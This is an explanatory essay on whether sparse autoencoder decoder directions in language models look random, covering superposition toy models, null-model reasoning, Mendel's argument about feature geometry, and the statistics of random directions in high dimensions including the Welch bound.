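# Is the geometry of sparse autoencoder features random? The null model and what departures from it show

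## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and the idea of a null model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. Each part has a direction in a high-dimensional space. Feature geometry is the arrangement of these directions, including which ones lie close together, which point opposite ways, and whether some form clusters or circles. Several groups have reported considerable structure in this arrangement. But thousands of directions will always show some pattern, and one reading of the theory behind sparse autoencoders implies that the pattern should look random. Any reported structure therefore needs to be compared with what the directions would look like if there were no structure to find.

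### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A list of $n$ numbers can be treated as an arrow from the origin to a point in $n$-dimensional space, so it has a length and a direction. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this literature, the main activation for each token at each layer has 2,304 numbers.

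The single entries are mostly poor units for understanding. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron (one such entry) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their alternative was to treat directions as the units, and to suppose that any one activation is a sum of only a few of them:

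$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $b$ is a constant offset. The directions $d_j$ stay the same for every input, while the amounts $z_j$ change from token to token and are nearly all zero.

The autoencoder has to learn both the directions and a way of finding the amounts. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets whatever is too small to zero: $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. In the simplest version $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large open collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses a variant that also zeroes positive values below a learned threshold. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. The second half, the decoder, is the sum displayed above. It is linear, so an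 active latent always moves the reconstruction in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its value.

Training then adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the latents' values (L1), while Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of nonzero latents (L0). Without the penalty the exercise would be pointless, since any 2,304 independent directions, in positive and negative amounts, can rebuild every activation exactly. The penalty makes training favour directions that can describe each activation with few active latents. For example, the Gemma 2 2B autoencoder studied in *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) has about 16,000 latents,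 of which 41 on average are active at a time.

The decoder direction of a latent is its vector $d_j$, scaled to length one. Gemma Scope's training procedure resets every $d_j$ to that length after each update. An L1 penalty requires a rule like this, because otherwise halving every $z_j$ and doubling every $d_j$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### A latent is a candidate for a feature

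A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. Early papers used "feature" for both. Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the learned directions to distinguish them from features, and later work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction. The distinction matters for geometry because the theory makes predictions about features, while all the measurements are of latents.

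The definition of a feature remains somewhat open. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with the third in mind, that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

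Even if features are real, a sparse autoencoder can miss them and still reconstruct activations fairly well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the latents are the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, which were random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, one design (TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about two thirds of the variance, which would often be considered respectable, but recovered almost none of the features. In one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent within 37 degrees. When some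 features were much rarer than others, which is closer to real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. Real activations surely differ from these artificial ones in many ways, so the percentages may not carry over.

Researchers choose the number of latents in an autoencoder, so it doesn't indicate how many features there are. A wider autoencoder often splits one broad latent into several narrower ones. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents across its autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues note that many probably overlap.

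### Cosine similarity and the Gram matrix

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The Gram matrix is a square table of the cosine similarities between all decoder directions, with entries $G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$. For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, the table covers about 134 million distinct pairs.

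The Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of vectors, determines their arrangement up to a rotation or reflection. Similarly, a table of distances between cities is enough to redraw the map, except for which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image. This makes the Gram matrix the right object for questions about geometry, since rotating the whole space changes the vectors' entries, and thus what each neuron responds to, but leaves every angle the same. The matrix doesn't record what the latents stand for or when they fire, so a claim that related concepts sit close together needs that information as well.

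### Superposition

An $n$-dimensional space has room for at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than $n$ features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature contributes to the reading of another.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), places their directions at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has cosine similarity −1/2. The dot product of the activation with each feature's direction gives the readout for that feature.

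| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference on B and C is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the output is exactly right. When A and B are both active, only those two features appear in the output, each at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell those two inputs apart.

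So the scheme depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%, and the network might do better to store two features at right angles and leave out the third.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny models to see which arrangement a network would learn. The input was a list of artificial features, each zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each model used a linear map to compress this list into fewer dimensions, and was trained to reconstruct the list using the transpose of the same map, a bias and a ReLU.

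When the features were always active, the model represented each of the most important ones in its own dimension and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in the same number of dimensions. With two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, it represented four features at 80% sparsity, arranged as two antipodal pairs (exactly opposite directions). At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

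Shi and colleagues calculate when an antipodal pair reduces error. In their example, two features are either 0 or 1, each is present with probability $p$, and only one dimension is available to store them. Storing one feature and reporting the other as always absent gives an average squared error of $p$. Storing them in opposite directions and reading each with a ReLU fails only when both are present, which gives an error of $2p^2$. The pair has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is fifty times smaller.

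In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important, equally sparse and independent features in 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. For directions of length one, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosine similarities with all the features, including itself. An antipodal pair gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and a triangle gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Although any value between 0 and 1 was possible, the fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a shape: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The 30-dimensional space split into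 small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing one shape, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its shape.

This geometry is highly ordered, which shows that superposition does not always scatter features at random. But the features in that experiment were interchangeable, so nothing about a feature determined which corner of which shape it occupied.

Much of this may not hold outside the toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block instead of many small shapes. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the account is incomplete when features co-occur, as they do in real text. Sun and Stolfo (2025),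 in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found antipodal pairs in real language models, among latents that fire very often. These pairs look like a different phenomenon, because the toy models formed pairs when features were sparse. They may arise only because a latent cannot go below zero, so an autoencoder needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to track a quantity up and down along one axis.

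### What a null model is

Suppose someone pushes 100 slices of buttered toast off a kitchen table and 62 land butter side down. She suspects the butter.

To test this she needs a null model, which is a specified way of generating data without the structure she is testing for. The obvious one has each slice land on either face with probability one half, independently of the others. She also needs a test statistic, a single number computed from the data, and can use the number of slices that land on the buttered side. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as hers if the null model is true. For 62 or more out of 100, it is about 0.01. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null model is true. The effect size is the distance between the result and the null model's prediction, in units we care about. Here it is 12 percentage points, the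 difference between 62% and the predicted 50%.

A very small p-value can accompany a small effect. If she had dropped 10,000 slices and 5,200 had landed butter side down, the p-value would be about 0.00003, far smaller than in her experiment, but the effect would also be smaller, at only 2 percentage points. With enough data, even a trivial departure from the null model becomes highly statistically significant, and an autoencoder with 134 million pairs of directions provides a lot of data.

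Now suppose she tries again with dry toast, marking the upper face of each slice with a pen, and 61 out of 100 land marked side down. The coin-flip model was wrong, as her p-value suggested, but the butter had little or nothing to do with it. A slice that starts face up and slides off a table of ordinary height may only have time for about half a turn. Rejecting a null model does not confirm any particular alternative, however small the p-value. Dry toast is also a null model, and a much better one for a question about butter, because it removes only the butter and keeps the table, the height and the push the same.

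The same reasoning applies to decoder directions. For example, Li and colleagues' null hypothesis was that latents that tend to fire together are spread uniformly through the space. In one comparison, they shuffled the cluster labels they had computed from the geometry, and in another they replaced the learned directions with random ones. A stronger association than in both comparisons shows that firing together and lying close together are related in that autoencoder, but not whether the language model arranged its concepts that way or the autoencoder's training pulled those latents together.

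## The argument that feature positions should carry no information

The idea that decoder directions should look random comes from treating superposition as a complete account of how a network stores information. If directions overlap only because the network has more features than dimensions, it shouldn't matter which feature gets which direction. Jake Mendel states this argument most clearly, though mainly to reject it, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 essay he wrote at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

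### Mendel's argument

Mendel starts from a standard for understanding. Someone fully understands an activation space if she can describe it to another person, in terms they both understand, well enough for that person to build a space that works equally well. The copy need not be identical. If superposition were the whole story, her description would have three parts:

1. a list of the features, each in words (he imagines 100 million of them);
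2. the rule that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present in the input;
3. the remark that the placement of the directions doesn't matter, so "any nearly orthogonal overcomplete basis will do" (overcomplete means more directions than dimensions).

She isn't allowed to simply send the decoder matrix. The matrix would reproduce the space, but so would the network's own weights, and nobody understands either table of numbers.

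The remark about placement seems reasonable. Suppose that the cosine similarity between any two directions is between -0.02 and 0.02, and that at most 10 features are active at once, each with strength 1. The dot product with an active feature's direction is then at least 0.82, and with an absent feature's direction at most 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 always separates them. If we swap the directions for "cheese" and "Tuesday", every number in this argument stays the same. Such sets of directions can also be very large. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read them all linearly. By that formula, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the number of dimensions if $k$ stays fixed.

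For the test to be fair, the builder of the copy must be able to change the later layers too. The original layers read each feature along its original direction, so even a rotation would break them. Elhage and colleagues note that you can apply a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words), undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Such a transformation can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so it can change the cosine similarities without changing what the model does.

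If the three-part description were complete, only noise would remain in the positions. UMAP, a program that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together where possible, should therefore turn the decoder directions into "a random mess". Mendel points out that the maps are instead full of recognisable neighbourhoods. The narrow latents that split off from a broad one tend to be related to it in position as well as meaning, and the days of the week lie on a circle in order. He concludes that superposition is incomplete, and that a model would be less able to use a copy with the right features in the wrong places. He grants that autoencoders also reconstruct imperfectly and that descriptions of latents are often poor, but argues that his conclusion would stand even if researchers had solved both problems.

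The argument's weak step is from "nothing important remains" to "nothing remains", because training might leave a pattern in the positions that no later layer uses. A tidy map is good evidence that positions are related to meaning, but it can't show that the network would do worse if they weren't.

### Three meanings of "random"

"Random" could mean several things here, and the same map can count against one of them and leave the others untouched.

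The claim that feature positions are random could mean that the labels are exchangeable, so that positions are unrelated to meaning. If we kept all the directions fixed and shuffled which feature has which direction, the result would be just as probable as the original. The claim could also mean that each direction is drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere. A weaker claim is that positions are random given co-occurrence. How often features are active together may then affect where they lie, but once we know those frequencies, nothing else about the features helps us predict their positions.

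Labels can be exchangeable even when the directions are far from uniform. For example, four features (cheese, Tuesday, French and negation) could be randomly assigned to directions pointing at the four corners of a square in two dimensions. The angle between any two directions would be 90 or 180 degrees, which independent draws from a circle would essentially never produce, but a feature's position would carry no information about its meaning. The toy models with 400 interchangeable features also had exchangeable labels and non-uniform directions.

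Suppose we pick twelve points on a circle at random and then number them 1 to 12 going clockwise. Numbering the points doesn't move them, so they will pass a test of uniformity as often as any other random points. But if we had assigned the numbers at random, the chance of getting them in order, from any starting point and in either direction, would have been about one in 20 million. So a test that uses only the angles can miss a perfect relationship between position and meaning.

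Directions can also look uniform because only a tiny fraction of pairs are related. Suppose that 16,384 latents form 8,192 pairs, that the two latents in each pair are closest to each other in both meaning and direction, and that everything else is random. The related pairs make up only 0.006% of the 134 million possible pairs, so a histogram of all the cosine similarities would barely show them, even though every latent has a meaningful neighbour.

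If feature geometry is random given co-occurrence, the features for "December" and "Christmas" may still lie close together, because they are often active in the same text. The geometry would not be random in this sense if two kinds of feature pair co-occurred equally often but had systematically different angles.

A clump of unlabelled dots on a map counts against uniform directions, provided the mapping program didn't create the clump. If the dots in the clump all represent features related to law, that counts against exchangeable labels. Neither observation counts against the most modest version, randomness given co-occurrence, because legal terms tend to appear together. So the maps in Mendel's argument, even taken at face value, don't refute that version.

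### Does it matter which features interfere?

The third part of the description assumes that a feature can share its space with any others at the same price. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out a case in which this is exactly true. Their small network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, but has fewer dimensions than inputs. Each input is a feature, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss is

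$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (\kappa-1)\sum_i (\|w_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, $v_i$ is its importance, and $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is larger for sparser features. The first sum measures how well the network represents each feature and the second measures interference. For a feature of given length, only the sum of its squared overlaps matters. With vectors of length one, a single overlap of 0.5 costs the same as an overlap of 0.3 with one feature and 0.4 with another, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Scherlis and colleagues show that the whole loss depends only on each feature's length and its capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension that it gets. The identity of its neighbours drops out.

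This argument depends on the features being independent. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either 0 or 1 and have to share a single dimension. Suppose also that we read them with a dot product and a ReLU, as in the earlier toy models.

| Arrangement | A and B always occur together (correct reading 1, 1) | A and B never occur together; A is active (correct reading 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, each of length 1/√2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
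| Opposite directions, each of length 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both arrangements give each feature exactly half a dimension. But each is perfect for one kind of data and bad for the other, so total interference can't be the only thing that matters.

Prieto and colleagues call the top left case constructive interference, because A's own short vector supplies only half of A's reading and B supplies the other half. They show that in a linear autoencoder the interference on each feature is exactly proportional to the feature itself, as long as the data vary along no more directions than the autoencoder has dimensions. Sharing a direction also needs smaller weights, since the squared lengths in the table add up to 1 for the shared direction and 2 for the opposite ones. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, therefore pushes towards sharing.

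They tested this on an autoencoder that compresses a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from WikiText-103. With 200 dimensions, a map of the words' directions showed clusters of verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, and adding weight decay brought them back. The autoencoder was trained only on which words occur together, so clusters by meaning are compatible with positions being random given co-occurrence, even though they rule out exchangeable labels.

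Related features need not lie close together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features co-occur, training put those features at right angles when there was room, and side by side only when there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. One model had two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so they overlapped less with each other than with features in the other set. A researcher who tested only whether related features lie unusually close together would miss this.

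Co-occurrence may not be the main influence on feature positions. Bricken and colleagues suspect that similarity in features' effects on the model's output matters more. Their example is base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One latent fires mostly on digits in base64 and another mostly on letters, so they probably don't fire on the same token very often. But they predict nearly the same next tokens, apart from digits, and their directions are close. If this explanation is right and the case is typical, feature directions aren't random even after accounting for co-occurrence. But this is one example from a one-layer model, and I expect the two explanations to be hard to separate in general, because features with similar effects often appear in similar text.

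### How training picks an arrangement

Scherlis and colleagues also describe every arrangement that uses all the available capacity. The features fall into blocks that occupy orthogonal subspaces, and they interfere only within their block. Rotating the whole space or reassigning features to different positions keeps the capacity fully used. If the features are independent and equally important, it also leaves the loss unchanged. All 15 ways to put six such features into three antipodal pairs therefore have the same loss, and which one a model learns depends on whatever differs between training runs, such as the random initial weights. Treating feature labels as exchangeable is thus most justified when features are independent and equally important.

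Whether training finds a good arrangement can also depend on chance. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent did not easily move between a pentagon and two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature left out, so they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

Real features differ in importance, in frequency and in which other features they occur with, and each difference can make one arrangement better than another. We can test how much of the arrangement remains arbitrary by training the same network twice from different random starts. Bricken and colleagues did this with two one-layer models and matched each latent from one to the most similar latent from the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72. The two latents that respond to Arabic script had an activation correlation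 of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both raised the scores of Arabic tokens, while their many small effects on other tokens looked almost like noise and didn't match.

Arbitrary overlaps would produce this kind of mismatch, so I take it as some evidence that training leaves the small overlaps to chance. The evidence is indirect because the mismatch concerns overlaps between latents and output tokens, not overlaps between latents.

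By contrast, Gong, Lai and colleagues find in *Signal in the Noise* that seemingly odd combinations of concepts carry over between models with different architectures and training regimes. They attribute these combinations to stable semantic associations that people don't yet fully understand. Both results could be right if the larger overlaps are systematic and the smaller ones accidental. Training on similar text could also give different models similar overlaps, in which case the shared pattern would again come from co-occurrence.

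### A packed arrangement is not a random one

If blindfolded people put down towels on a beach, some towels will overlap and there will be wide gaps elsewhere. If the people can see and want to keep away from strangers, they will space their towels fairly evenly. The second arrangement is much more orderly, even though nobody cares who their neighbours are.

Directions in superposition tend to be more evenly spaced than random ones, at least when features are independent and interference hurts the model's performance. Five directions drawn at random in a plane have a 94% chance of including two within 36 degrees of each other, while in a regular pentagon no two are closer than 72 degrees. Before their experiments, Bricken and colleagues had in mind an "isotropic superposition model", in which features repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced. Uniform random directions would be less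 even than that, and the clumps they actually found are less even still. So real directions can be either more even or more clumped than uniform random ones, and repulsion can explain only the greater evenness.

The difference shrinks when there are many features. For 16,384 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosine similarities between one direction and all the others add up to about 7.1 on average. In the best packing, the average is about 6.1. By this measure, which ignores the ReLU, random placement could be only a little worse than the best packing, and a good packing might be hard to distinguish from random directions at a glance.

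The claim that any nearly orthogonal set of directions will do requires exchangeable labels, but it doesn't require the directions to be uniformly distributed. Showing that decoder directions aren't uniform therefore doesn't refute it.

### Do the correlations give the game away?

Mendel suggests that a defender of superposition should perhaps specify the correlations between features as well, and treat only the remaining details as random. He is unsure whether anyone can be said to understand a huge table of correlations. A reader who later reviewed the essay favourably had one complaint, that this concession is "giving the entire game away". If "correlations" means the cosine similarities between directions, the reader is right, because the matrix of these similarities, the Gram matrix, determines all the directions up to a rotation or reflection. It is also larger than the decoder matrix,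 which Mendel refused to accept as an explanation. For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the Gram matrix has 134 million distinct entries and the decoder matrix has 38 million.

But "correlations" could also mean how often features are active together, which depends on the text and how the network responds to it. That is a smaller concession. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, with each feature most strongly correlated with its neighbours. In ReLU autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that mirrored the ring. With six to ten dimensions, they formed antipodal pairs. With twelve, they were at right angles and the ring had disappeared. The features' correlations were the same throughout, so predicting the geometry also requires knowing the number of dimensions and how training uses them.

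One commenter on the essay proposed a narrower version of the hypothesis to avoid the problem, in which the total interference a feature receives from all the others matters, but not which features cause it or how much each contributes. This is more demanding than allowing arbitrary correlations but less demanding than saying that any nearly orthogonal set will do, because the total still has to be right. The commenter thought the evidence had already more or less falsified this version.

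I think that's correct for real networks, if the clusters in the maps are real. But the narrower version is what Scherlis and colleagues derived for independent features, and the two-feature table shows how it fails without independence. Its failure should therefore make us doubt independence before we doubt superposition. A network could well pack more features than dimensions into its activations and also position them according to which features occur together. The clumps persuaded Bricken and colleagues that their earlier picture lacked something important, but other observations, such as the number of interpretable latents they found, left them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true.

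### Three options for a fuller theory

Mendel sees three ways the remaining structure might be explained. One possibility is a hodgepodge of separate explanations for particular structures, such as a circle, a tetrahedron or a crowded region, with no general theory. He considers this plausible but thinks it is far too early to settle for it.

Alternatively, researchers might add to superposition a general theory of where feature directions lie. The nearest existing idea, which Mendel credits to Anthropic, is that features form a tree. Broad latents from a small autoencoder are the parents of the narrower latents they split into in a larger one. Ideally, the distance between two features on the tree would also reflect how differently the network treats them in later computation. Mendel expects the full structure to be richer than a tree, and finds it hard to see how one could account for features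 arranged in a circle.

He gives "quite substantial probability" to the option that a new theory replaces superposition altogether and explains the success of sparse autoencoders as a side effect. To motivate this, he imagines a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and the distance between two points is the difference in meaning between the sentences. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. The points form clusters because the internet contains many similar sentences. These clusters are a by-product of arranging those particular sentences by meaning, rather than what the space is made of, and any good semantic space would have them.

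If training a sparse autoencoder is like clustering, the autoencoder would find a "blue" latent and a "boat" latent in this space and reconstruct the points reasonably well. The latents would be easy to interpret and their directions would show plenty of structure, even though the space isn't made up of a list of features with directions. Or suppose some activations lie evenly around a circle and an autoencoder covers it with evenly spaced latents. With six latents, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and with twelve, 0.87. The circle is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how many latents the researcher chose to train.

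Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* similarly describes each latent as capturing only part of a curved surface. Bricken and colleagues had also suggested that curved families of features might be why latents keep splitting as autoencoders get wider.

Mendel doesn't claim that activation spaces are semantic spaces. He says this alternative to superposition is most plausible while autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and descriptions of their latents remain rough. As both improve, fewer other theories could explain their success.

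## What random directions look like in high dimensions

The simplest null model for feature geometry, the isotropic null, draws every direction independently and uniformly from the sphere. Its only settings are the number of directions and the number of dimensions, so we can calculate nearly everything about it in advance. Our example uses 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma 2 2B autoencoder described earlier. We can simulate one such direction by drawing 2,304 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its Euclidean length.

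### The cosine of one random pair

If we rotate the sphere so that the first of two random directions points to the north pole, their cosine similarity is the height $t$ of the second above the equator. The distribution of cosine similarities therefore depends on how much of the sphere's surface lies at each height.

The points at height $t$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. In $n$ dimensions, the size of that smaller sphere is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(n-2)/2}$. A thin band around it is a little wider than its height because the surface slopes there, which contributes a factor of $(1-t^2)^{-1/2}$. Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, state with its constant:

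$$f(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(n-3)/2}$$

The gamma functions only make the total probability equal to one. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and one pair in ten has a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. In 2,304 dimensions the exponent is 1,150.5. Raising 0.99 to that power gives about 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.1 is roughly a hundred thousand times less likely than a cosine near zero.

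The mean is zero because the two hemispheres are mirror images. The squares of a unit vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average squared height is $1/n$. Since the mean is zero, this is also the variance. The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, which here is 1/48, or about 0.021. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.041 and 0.041, and so are within 2.4 degrees of a right angle.

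For large $n$ the density is very close to a normal curve with that standard deviation. Vershynin (2025) proves this for the projection of a random point onto any fixed axis in the standard textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*. Cai and colleagues prove it for the histogram of all the angles in a set of random directions, however fast the number of directions grows relative to the number of dimensions. So our histogram should be a narrow bell centred on zero, and very smooth because it includes 134 million pairs.

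The cosines aren't all independent. If A has a cosine of 0.9 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a cosine of at least 0.62. But any two cosines are independent, even when their pairs share a direction, which is enough to calculate how much the count in each histogram bin should vary from one random set to another.

### The closest pairs

A list of 134 million cosines is too long to read, so people sort it and look at the largest values. To interpret those values, they need to know how large the top cosines would be by chance. The expected number of pairs above a given cosine is the total number of pairs multiplied by the area under the density curve beyond that cosine.

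| Cosine above | Expected number of pairs out of 134 million |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 million |
| 0.08 | 8,100 |
| 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.00003 |

The number of pairs falls steeply as the similarity threshold rises. One set of random directions has about 100 pairs with cosine similarity above 0.10, give or take ten, but we would have to generate about 30,000 sets to expect a single pair above 0.15.

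We can estimate the median of the largest cosine by treating the number of pairs above a threshold as a Poisson variable, as if the pairs were independent rare events. The chance that no pair exceeds the threshold is then $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of pairs that do. This chance is one half when $\lambda$ is 0.69. With the exact density, this happens at a cosine of 0.119. The largest cosine falls between 0.114 and 0.128 in nine sets out of ten. Cai and colleagues prove that the Poisson approximation is valid in the limit, even though the pairs are dependent, and their limiting formula also gives a median of 0.119. The cruder rule $\sqrt{4\ln m / n}$ for $m$ directions, which keeps only the leading term, gives 0.130.

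The same calculation for one direction and the other 16,383 gives a median cosine of 0.082 between a direction and its nearest neighbour, with 90% of these cosines between 0.074 and 0.094. A typical direction is therefore 85 degrees from its nearest neighbour, and the closest two directions in the set are still 83 degrees apart.

These extremes grow slowly with the number of directions, as the medians for 2,304 dimensions show.

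| Directions | Pairs | Nearest neighbour of one direction | Largest cosine of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| 1,024 | 524,000 | 0.067 | 0.098 |
| 16,384 | 134 million | 0.082 | 0.119 |
| 1,048,576 | 550 billion | 0.101 | 0.145 |

From the third row to the last, the number of pairs grows by a factor of about 4,100, but the largest cosine rises by less than a quarter. The number of dimensions matters much more. Cai and colleagues calculate that a correlation as large as 0.615 can arise by chance among 50 random points in 30 dimensions. Anyone who projects decoder directions down to 30 dimensions and then looks for similar pairs should expect to find some.

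Cai and colleagues also use the smallest angle between any pair to test for uniformity, rejecting it when that angle is too small. In their simulations the test was often weak. With five-dimensional normal data, it rejected uniformity in only 18% of samples when the correlations between coordinates were 0.5, and in 99% when they were 0.9. Because the test uses only the closest pair, it can easily miss a moderate distortion that affects all pairs, and it can't detect a large empty region on the sphere.

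### The Welch bound

How much better could a deliberate arrangement do? In 1974 Lloyd Welch answered this for communications engineers. As *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) recounts, he wanted signals for multichannel communication that interfere with one another as little as possible. For $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, with $m > n$, his simplest bound is

$$\max_{i\neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

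For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the right-hand side is 0.0193, so at least one pair must overlap by at least that much, however the directions are arranged.

Strohmer and Heath's proof in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* uses the Gram matrix, the table of all the cosines. This matrix has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to the sum of the diagonal, $m$. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries. If $n$ numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the squared entries must add up to at least $m^2/n$. The diagonal accounts for $m$ of this. Dividing the rest among the $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives an average squared cosine of at least $(m-n)/(n(m-1))$, and the largest squared cosine off the diagonal must be at least as large as the average.

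This argument bounds the average, and the bound on the worst pair follows from it. *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* (2016) notes that Welch's own proof also went through the average. An arrangement can meet the bound on the average exactly while its worst pair is well above the bound for the worst pair. In the pentagon from the toy models, for example, the average squared cosine between directions is 0.375, the smallest possible for five directions in a plane. The corresponding lower bound on the worst pair's absolute cosine is 0.61, but the pentagon's worst pair has a cosine of −0.81, and no other five directions in a plane do better.

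Strohmer and Heath show that a set of directions reaches the bound on the worst pair only if all the overlaps have the same size and the directions use every dimension equally. In real space, this also requires $m$ to be no larger than $n(n+1)/2$, which is about 2.7 million here. Our $m$ is small enough, but our case still can't reach the bound. If every overlap were $c$ or $-c$, dividing the off-diagonal part of the Gram matrix by $c$ would leave a matrix of ones and minus ones, with zeros on the diagonal. This matrix would have two eigenvalues, one of them $-1/c$. Because they would occur a different number of times, both would have to be whole numbers, but $1/c$ would be 51.8. The true optimum for our case is therefore somewhat above 0.0193.

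The smallest achievable maximum overlap may not be far above the lower bound. Strohmer and Heath describe sets of roughly $n^2$ vectors with complex entries whose overlaps are all either 0 or $1/\sqrt{n}$, for suitable values of $n$. In 2,304 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.021. Decoder directions have real entries, so these constructions don't carry over directly, but they make it unlikely that 0.12 is close to the best possible.

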